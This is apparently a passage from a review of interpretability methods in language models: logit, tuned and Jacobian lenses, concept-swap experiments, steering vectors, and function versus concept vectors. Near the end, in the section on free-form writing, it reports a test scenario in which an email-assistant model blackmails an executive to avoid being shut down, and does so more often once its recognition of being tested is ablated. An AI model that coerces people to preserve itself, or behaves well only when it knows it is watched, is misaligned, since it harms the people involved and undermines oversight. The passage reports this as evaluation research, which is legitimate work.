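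They checked the logit lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe its content. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes recovered the answer and the logit lens did not.

Li and colleagues found that the tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps. Their test was easier than comparing top tokens, because two lenses agree whenever both give one particular token a low probability, which may happen at most steps. Picking the same token out of a whole vocabulary is much harder. This difference may explain why He and colleagues found less agreement in Qwen, where a Jacobian lens and a simple regression lens, both fitted on English, had different top tokens on 49% to 92% of prompts. Agreement is also weaker support than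 it looks, because the lenses use the same activations and unembedding matrix and so may share errors.

Li and colleagues support their conclusion better with an experiment on the text itself. When they replaced the text of steps that came after the apparent commitment, the models' accuracy barely changed. They also tried deleting the answer token's direction from the activation, at strengths from 1 to 10, and reported the strength with the largest effect. This test is less convincing because only a strength of 1 removes the component exactly. A strength of 10 replaces it with one nine times as long in the opposite direction, which could disrupt a model that never used the original.

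Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared logit lens readouts with cosine similarity. They gave three models pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as a river bank and a bank for money. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine between the two activations of the word fell from 0.93 in the early layers to 0.79 in the middle, then rose to 0.83 in the late layers. The divergence between the logit lens predictions kept growing, from about 2 in the early layers to 11 in the middle and 16 in the late layers. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. Two activations can therefore become more similar in the late layers while the predictions read from them become less similar.

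This would be expected if softmax magnifies small differences in angle and a few directions affect the output far more than others. Some of the growth may also come from the lens working better in late layers. Scott and colleagues then swapped the two late activations, and about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens moved with them. This confirms that the activations still differed between the senses, but it gives little evidence about how the model uses that difference. Close to the output, the prediction at a position depends almost entirely on the activation there, so swapping the activations nearly has to swap the predictions.

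### The claims a readout can support

A lens reading by itself can support an availability claim. If "flower" scores higher on prompts about flowers than on other prompts, the activation carries information about flowers. The logit lens has an advantage over a probe here because it involves no training and so cannot overfit. But a low score doesn't show that the information is absent, as the early decision about the output language illustrates.

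A token's lens score can also carry information that isn't part of the token's meaning. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked questions such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes on only the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers. The probes recovered much of the information in the full activations, including properties that the question never mentioned, such as an object's material. Recovering the material from these scores doesn't show that the score for "yes" represents it.

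A reading alone can't establish a tracking claim, because a token is not a concept. One vector serves every sense of "bug", so a high score doesn't show whether the model is representing insects or software. He and colleagues could tell which sense applied in their example, about a programmer filing a report, only after splitting the score into features. A reading also doesn't establish that the model uses the decoded information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, conclude that decoded tokens show at most what one can recover from an activation. A reading can't establish a sharing claim either, because two activations can have the same top token even when most of each vector is unrelated to the token scores.

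The same limits apply to deceit. Suppose "lie" ranks high in the middle layers while a model writes a sales pitch. The model may be about to lie to the customer, but it may also have detected that the customer is lying, or be predicting a story in which somebody lies.

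## The Jacobian lens and tests that swap concepts

A high reading for "lie" would mean more if researchers had chosen the direction for its effect on what the model says, and if changing the activation along that direction changed the model's answers as they had predicted. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The AI company Anthropic published their method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026, and other researchers have since tested it on several open models.

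### Effect instead of resemblance

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the later layers added nothing, whereas the Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with an estimate of their average effect.

Suppose someone makes a tiny change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, also reaches later tokens, so it shifts the final activation at position $t$ and at every position $t'$ after it. For a small enough change, the shift is a linear function of the change. The matrix that describes this function is called a Jacobian, and its entries are derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues average it over starting positions, over present and later positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

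$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. To see what the matrix adds, imagine a model with two coordinates that stores "spider" along the first axis in a middle layer and along the second axis at the end. The middle activation is (1, 0) and the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1), so the logit lens gives a score of 0. In this model, increasing the first coordinate in the middle layer increases the second coordinate at the end by the same amount, so the Jacobian turns (1, 0)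 into (0, 1) and the Jacobian lens gives a score of 1.

Leaving normalisation aside, one can rewrite the score of a token with unembedding vector $w$ as

$$w\cdot(J_\ell h)=(J_\ell^{\top}w)\cdot h=v\cdot h$$

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens measures an activation's similarity to a vector. The logit lens uses the token's output vector, while the Jacobian lens uses $v$, the direction in which a small change to the activation most raises the token's score, on average, now or later in the text. An activation therefore scores high on the Jacobian lens if it is of a kind that tends to make the model say the token.

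The averaging is meant to isolate this general tendency. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" would also raise the score of "8". In most other texts it wouldn't, so averaging largely removes this effect and keeps the effect on the word "spider". The lens therefore describes what small changes do across ordinary text, and an activation in a particular prompt may behave differently. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens as a linear approximation of this kind and find that its readings mostly reflect a few concepts and the near future.

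Including later tokens is important to the lens's performance. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions that considered only the present token did only slightly better than the logit lens. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. His example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models seem to look up "basketball" as soon as they reach "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a likely later one.

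Derivatives also avoid a weakness of the tuned lens, which learns from correlations. If two features always occur together and only the second affects the output, a regression can attribute part of the effect to the first, while the derivative with respect to the first is zero.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known but unstated intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered the step most often on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual questions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They consider this an advantage because a lens that predicts the answer too early hides the steps before it.

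The comparison also showed that two lenses can have similar vectors for the same token and still rarely agree on the top token. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the logit and tuned lens vectors for the same token had an average cosine of about 0.9, yet the lenses' top tokens almost never matched. Nearly all of the difference came from a constant that the tuned lens adds regardless of the input. In later layers, the cosine between the Jacobian and logit lens vectors rose from near 0 to about 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely matched.

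### Exchanging two concepts

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activation, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

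Let $v_s$ be the lens vector for the original word, $v_t$ the vector for its replacement, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ the amounts of each that best account for the activation. The swap exchanges these two amounts and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors alone. Written out, it is

$$h'=h+(c_s-c_t)(v_t-v_s)$$

If $v_s=(1,0,0)$ and $v_t=(0,1,0)$, the swap changes the activation $(5,1,7)$ to $(1,5,7)$. Gurnee and colleagues apply this swap at every token position across a range of layers.

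The test is demanding because the predicted answer differs from both of the swapped words. If the swap merely promoted the word it inserts, the model would output "ant". Over 50 two-step questions, with a replacement drawn at random from the same category, the predicted answer became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

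In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues computed concept directions without using the lens. For each intermediate concept in 90 questions, they computed a difference-of-means direction from prompts that implied the concept in various ways. They then split each direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder.

| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Predicted answer came top |
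|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | – | 60% |
| Part made of lens vectors | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens components held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

The remainder has a cosine of about 0.92 to 0.95 with the full direction, while the part made of lens vectors has a cosine of only 0.32 to 0.39. Choosing the part with the higher cosine would therefore have meant keeping the wrong one. The last row suggests that even the remainder's effect came mostly from later layers converting it back into the form that the lens reads.

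If the model has one reusable representation of France, the same swap should change the answers to different questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but no number swaps did. A swap was more likely to work if, before the swap, the activation had a high cosine similarity with the original word's lens vector, so similarity helped predict causal effect in this experiment. The number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers in some other way, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

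Whether the model uses a concept also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the question. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Over eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. The lens readings were therefore similar even though the model relied on the concept in the first task and, in the second, either ignored it or represented it in some other way.

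### Following a sum through the layers

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the order of the steps is known. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model that works step by step should reach 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, the lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers.

Gurnee and colleagues checked these depths without using the lens. They averaged the activations over many sums in which the first result was some other number, subtracted the average for sums in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. This changed the final answer as predicted only around the 71% mark. Replacing 42 in the same way worked around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only near the end. Nanda finds this persuasive because a second method located the same steps at the same depths, though the sampled layers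 were too far apart to show how sharp the boundaries are.

In one experiment on Sonnet 4.5, researchers swapped the number 63 into two different steps of the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A fixed resemblance between "63" and a particular answer could hardly explain both results. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70, since 21 × 3 + 7 is 70. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition either happens outside the directions that the lens finds or uses different directions for those numbers. All of these swaps are on one sum, so they show that the method can work but give a poor estimate of how often it does.

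### France and Paris

The main rival explanation is that the model never performs the second step. Nanda illustrates it with the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose that swapping France for China changes the answer from Paris to Beijing. The later layers may have looked up the capital of whichever country they found. Alternatively, "France" and "Paris" may have similar vectors, so the swap also removes some "Paris" and adds some "Beijing".

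In a more structured version of this idea, the vector for "France" is a general Frenchness plus a component for being a country, and "Paris" is the same Frenchness plus a component for being a capital. The model works out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, then adds the two. Since a swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, we can calculate what each swap would do:

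$$v_{\text{China}}-v_{\text{France}}=(\text{Chinese}+\text{country})-(\text{French}+\text{country})=\text{Chinese}-\text{French}$$

$$v_{\text{Beijing}}-v_{\text{Paris}}=(\text{Chinese}+\text{capital})-(\text{French}+\text{capital})=\text{Chinese}-\text{French}$$

The two swaps shift the activations in exactly the same direction. A 70% success rate for swapping countries can't rule out the rival explanation, however many questions it covers, because that explanation also predicts successes.

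The layers at which each swap works can help distinguish the two explanations. If the rival explanation is right, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should work at the same depth. If the model takes two steps, there should be layers where the activation contains France but not yet Paris. Swapping the countries at those layers changes what the later layers look up, while swapping the capitals does little because $c_s-c_t$ is close to zero when neither capital is present. After the model has looked up the capital, swapping the capitals works and swapping the countries does little.

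Gurnee and colleagues ran both swaps on Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both versions of the rival explanation. It is the right test, but it has two gaps. The result is a median over successful swaps, so a minority of them could still depend on a shared component. The test also depends on the lens finding the direction for "Paris" as accurately in the middle layers as the direction for "France". Otherwise, the capital swap could fail in those layers just because the lens is inaccurate.

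Some of the other examples are harder to account for with the rival explanation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was given a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both directions, and there is no obvious reason for the vector of "switch" to resemble that of "B". Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result.

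He is also impressed by a rhyming couplet in which swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". This suggests that the model picks a rhyme before choosing the words that lead up to it. But "morning" and "light" often occur together, so similar vectors might explain this example.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda's review includes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They computed the lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000. This should matter little, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 texts worked almost as well. They had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer.

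| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Intermediate steps in another language | Replicated, for reading and for swaps |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak positive effect |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

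For the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept at first seemed to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate", which is close to what the rival explanation predicts. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are linearly related. He attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to experimenter error or a weaker model.

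These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has tested them. Nanda says the team replicated the core claims, and he believes models have a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. The replication supports this belief for translation and spelling. It gives no independent support for the three experiments that bear most directly on multi-step reasoning, so the case against the France and Paris explanation still rests on results from Anthropic's own models.

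### Swaps in other models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the swaps on three looped transformers, which are models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. The first row of the table shows results for swaps meant to change which item the model names. A swap in that row is a success if the new item reaches the model's top five candidates.

| Test | Claude models | Looped model 1 | Looped model 2 | Looped model 3 |
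|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-step questions | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One swap, several questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

The first looped model did about as well as the smallest Claude model on two-step questions. In the third looped model, the lens directions controlled what the model named almost perfectly but had very little effect on its reasoning. A direction's control over what the model names is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons with the concept, at least in this architecture.

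Timing explains some failed swaps in ordinary transformers. *MicroLens* (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on prompts that ask for a word's opposite. By layer 21 or 22, the information needed from the word has already passed to the tokens after it, so changing the word's own activation no longer affects the answer. A swap must happen before this point but after the lens can detect both words. Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. No layer met both conditions for "comfortable" and "unfold", because the lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23. The model had already used the word by then, so a failed swap doesn't show that a model ignores a concept.

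In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to models that answer questions about images. Their swaps redirected answers that required several steps of reasoning, and the effects generally grew when they used a set of related tokens for each concept instead of its name alone. To apply the lens to image activations, they first had to subtract the average activation over a set of reference photographs, because otherwise the same uninformative tokens ranked near the top whatever the picture showed.

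### Concepts that have no token

Huang and Wang's larger sets help with a basic limit of the method. It has one vector per token, but many concepts have no token of their own. "Prompt injection" appears in the lens as two separate words, and "blackmail" only as "black". Even a complete list of tokens doesn't show how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts.

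Gurnee and colleagues' partial solution is the template lens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word and stop just before it, then averaged the activations at the end of these passages. With $\mu_w$ for this average, $\mu$ for the average over all words and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations, the word's direction is

$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

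where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. This is a whitened difference of means, and a theorem called Stein's lemma connects it to the Jacobian lens. If activations followed a normal distribution, and the probability $g$ that the next word is $w$ depended only on the activation $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(h)(h-\mu)]$$

The left side is the average effect of a small change on the probability of the word, which is nearly what the Jacobian lens measures. The right side is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$. Under these assumptions, a direction computed only from correlations is also the direction with the greatest average effect. Neither assumption holds exactly in a language model, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, shows the answer too early. But it does handle longer words. When asked for the nationality of the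 composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "German" after a swap of Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" couldn't produce that answer.

### Noise and false positives

Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of the lens's top tokens at some positions. They don't know whether these tokens reflect noise, concepts without a token of their own, or something real that they fail to recognise. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to look for changes made by fine-tuning and found that it brought up the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

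A refinement called the J++-lens reduces the noise by averaging the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations and then weighting the clusters. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, who developed it, chose the weights so that the lens would recover known intermediate steps. This improves the lens, but it also makes the lens's success at finding such steps weaker evidence that models represent them in this form.

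Noise in the lens's estimate of a concept's direction does more damage when researchers intervene on activations than when they read them. Suppose the concept's true direction is (1, 0), the lens's estimate is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (10, 0). The reading is 8 instead of 10, which may not affect the ranking. But removing the estimated component leaves (3.6, −4.8), so over a third of the concept remains and the activation has gained an unrelated component of −4.8. Subtracting more of the estimate until the first coordinate reaches zero leaves (0, −7.5). As Nanda points out, compensating for an incomplete removal in this way also increases the error.

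### When the model writes freely

Two-step questions have one-word answers that differ from the word the swap inserts, so a changed answer can't just be the model saying the inserted word. Longer responses don't have this safeguard against direct effects on word choice. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for about 30 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test partly caused the model's good behaviour.

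Nanda calls his alternative the boring hypothesis. Lens directions are constructed to be the ones that make a model produce particular words, so removing them may simply stop the model from writing "this is a fictional scenario". A model that has written that sentence reads it back and acts accordingly, so a model that hasn't may act differently even if it recognised the test equally well at the start. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in 180 responses without the intervention, including about 50 that didn't mention a test. But with only about 50 such responses, a blackmail rate of a few per cent among them could easily have gone unseen.

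Researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving the activations alone and blocking the same 30 tokens from the model's output. If blackmail became just as common, the effect would come from the missing words. If it stayed at zero, the directions would do more than promote those words.

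## Steering experiments: when similarity and causal effect come apart

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers usually add it to the activations or remove it, then observe what the model does. Adding a direction is called steering. If $h$ is the activation, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ a strength that the researcher chooses, the new activation is

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Removing a direction is called ablation, and it subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

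$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. A model can respond to steering along a direction that it doesn't normally rely on.

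Both tests need a control, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model. Suppose that adding a deceit direction makes a model lie in 30% of its replies instead of 10%. If adding a random vector of the same length raises the rate to 28%, the experiment provides very little evidence about deceit. *Angular Steering* (2025) included such a control. The method rotates activations within a plane to make a model refuse more or fewer requests. Rotating within a plane made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

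Random vectors are a fairly weak control. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that difference-of-means directions had about 90% more influence on a model's output than random directions of the same length, whether or not that influence favoured the intended concept. A stricter control would use either a difference-of-means direction for an unrelated concept or random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations.

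### Steering towards a meaning or a letter

Even a steering direction that beats its controls may not change what its name suggests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed directions from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. Steering towards "expected" might favour that judgement, or it might favour the letter C. To test this, they kept the directions fixed and changed which letter stood for which judgement.

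With the original letters, steering shifted the models' preference towards the target answer by 4.63 in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the five other letter assignments, steering shifted preference towards the original letter by 3.00 to 4.13 and towards the intended judgement by −0.97 to 2.18. A researcher who tested only the original letters would have attributed the whole effect to the judgement.

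Gao and colleagues then found up to 16 directions that most affect a model's choice between letters. They split each steering vector into the part along these directions and the remainder.

| Part of the steering vector | Share of squared length | Share of the letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| Within the letter-sensitive directions | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 1.0% |

The cosine between the steering vector and one of its parts is the square root of that part's share of the vector's squared length. The part responsible for the effect on letters therefore has a cosine of about 0.39 with the steering vector, while the remainder has a cosine of about 0.92 and almost none of the effect. Gao and colleagues also built a direction directly from the models' sensitivity to letters, which had a cosine of only 0.33 with the steering vector but about twice the effect.

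The result varies between models and tasks. Qwen followed the judgement more than the letter in a larger version of the test, and so did the models as a group on a dataset of moral judgements. The answer format can also matter. A published direction for sycophancy slightly lowered two Llama models' preference for sycophantic answers on multiple-choice questions, but made their written replies more sycophantic. A use claim based on multiple-choice questions may therefore not hold when the model writes freely.

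### Function vectors and concept vectors

In these experiments, a single direction mixed a concept with the format of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether a model has other components that represent the concept the same way in every format, and whether those components also drive its behaviour. They used seven tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or plural, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They gave two Llama and two Qwen models the same 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of task and format.

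They selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in two ways. The first was activation patching. A normal prompt might be "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". Its corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", no longer shows the task. They took a head's average output on normal prompts, inserted it into the corrupted one, and measured the head's causal effect as the increase in the probability of "dirty". The summed outputs of the heads with the largest effects form a **function vector**.

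The other method was RSA. For each head, they correlated the matrix of cosines between its outputs with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a task, regardless of format, and a 0 elsewhere. They then summed the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations to form a **concept vector**.

The two methods ranked mostly different heads highest. Their top-five lists had no heads in common in any model, and their top-20 lists shared at most four. The lists overlapped more further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about 10.

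In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors also grouped by prompt format. Those from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90 across different tasks, while those for the same task were nearly orthogonal between free-answer and multiple-choice prompts. Judging by cosine would therefore suggest that "give the opposite" is the same concept as "give the plural" but different from "choose the opposite". Concept vectors grouped mainly by task, although format still had some influence.

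To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed examples of one task with examples of translation into French. One prompt mixed opposites with translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added vectors for the opposites task.

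| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, free answer | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, free answer | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words for sugary and sweet, and multiple-choice answers start with the opening bracket. Function vectors therefore carried the format as well as the task. Across the tasks, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In a further test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give Spanish opposites. This is good evidence that concept vectors represent the task separately from the language.

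Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task, and activation patching didn't select the attention heads they come from. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors strengthen one that is already present. They suggest that the concept heads might detect the task and pass that information to the function heads, or might be a backup that the model rarely uses. Removing the concept heads' contribution from ordinary prompts would help decide between these explanations.

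One experiment also shows that nearly orthogonal vectors can play the same causal role. When Opiełka and colleagues inserted head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted free-answer prompts in English, the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. The heads with the largest effects were again mostly function heads. In the opposite direction, from free-answer to multiple-choice prompts, the largest increase was only 0.02, so the evidence that these heads play the same role in every format is weaker for multiple choice.

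If the vectors with the largest causal effects are not the most stable ones, evidence for a tracking claim and evidence for a use claim may come from different vectors. A researcher can't then combine the evidence into one claim about either vector. Suppose a model represented deceit this way. A detector based on the concept vector might work in many formats, but removing that vector might not stop the model from lying. A function vector found in sales conversations might control lying there and have no effect in code reviews. A low cosine similarity between the function vectors for these two settings wouldn't show that the model lacks a general concept of deceit.

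Nobody knows whether deceit works like these word tasks. The RSA method also selected for heads that distinguish all seven tasks at once, so it could have missed stable, causal heads devoted to a single task.

### Agreement among the training examples

Cosine similarity can still help predict whether steering will work. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each of 250 questions about a behaviour, Braun ran the model once with the answer that shows the behaviour appended and once with the answer that doesn't, then subtracted the second activation from the first. The steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences.

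Braun measured how well the differences agree by their average cosine with $s$. If two differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with each. Adding (1, 0) reproduces the small part that they share and misses the large part on which they disagree. In general, if each of the $n$ differences $\Delta_i$ has the same length $r$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\cos(\Delta_i,s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\Delta_i\cdot s}{r\,\|s\|}=\frac{s\cdot s}{r\,\|s\|}=\frac{\|s\|}{r}$$

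The steering vector $s$ is therefore shorter when the individual differences point in different directions. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as $s$, which implies an average cosine with $s$ of about 0.5. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below 0.25.

Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. This makes agreement a useful diagnostic, because researchers can compute it before steering. A likely explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours well and others badly, although Braun notes that the evidence is only correlational.

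The diagnostic has limits. Adding instructions and worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors didn't steer better. Vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed about equally well on average. So a low cosine between two vectors doesn't mean that they affect the behaviour differently. Some of the vectors did tend to succeed on different questions, however, so similar average performance doesn't mean that they work in the same way.

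Steering can also fail on a particular question even when agreement is high. It moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun measured only the model's preference between answers such as A and B, so confusion between letters and meanings may affect these results too. If the answer that shows the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B, the part of each difference that represents the letter changes sign between questions. This would lower the agreement even if the model represented the behaviour consistently.

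Other geometric predictors have had mixed success. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many learned directions. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the higher a feature's maximum cosine with any other feature, the lower its steerability score tended to be (rank correlation −0.49). *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the average activation difference and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. This is a reason for caution about Braun's result, because agreement between the individual differences affects the size of their average, but it doesn't contradict that result directly, since the individual differences may also vary in length between behaviours.

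### Why equally similar directions have unequal effects

Suppose a concept's direction is (1, 0), and adding a vector to the activations makes the later layers raise the score of the word "green" by the vector's first coordinate plus twice its second. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the concept's direction, but adding the first raises the score by 2.0, while adding the second lowers it by 0.4. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how the later layers respond to the part of a vector that is perpendicular to the concept's direction.

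Shafran and Geva split the effect of a direction into three factors. They first choose a set of words that express a concept and measure the total probability $q$ that the model gives them. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word, and let $J$ be the Jacobian that links the activation to all the words' scores. For a small step along $v$, the change in $q$ is approximately

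$$\Delta q\approx\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is a standard deviation across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability, and the correlation uses the same weights.

**Capacity** measures how unevenly the step changes the words' scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. **Responsiveness** is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when the concept's words have half of the probability, about 0.1 when they have 1%, and about 0.01 when they have 0.01%. **Alignment** is positive if the step raises the concept's words relative to the others and negative if it lowers them. In the example with "green", the direction (0.8, −0.6) has a fifth of the other direction's capacity, the same responsiveness, and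 the opposite alignment.

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models, using 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

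The formula multiplies the factors, so each was expected to matter. Their variation across contexts is more informative. For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most promote the concept's words. In most of the models, two such directions for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.2. When a direction from one context was applied in another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the second context's own best direction. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between many context-specific directions.

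The effect also depends on where in the text researchers intervene. Shafran and Geva considered adding a direction for green at different tokens in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". A small step at "green" had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as one at the final token.

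Their analysis also helps explain why good probes can be poor steering vectors. A probe can detect a concept using directions that have little effect on later layers. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to 128 high-capacity directions, the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the restriction removed had therefore helped little with detection and had made steering worse.

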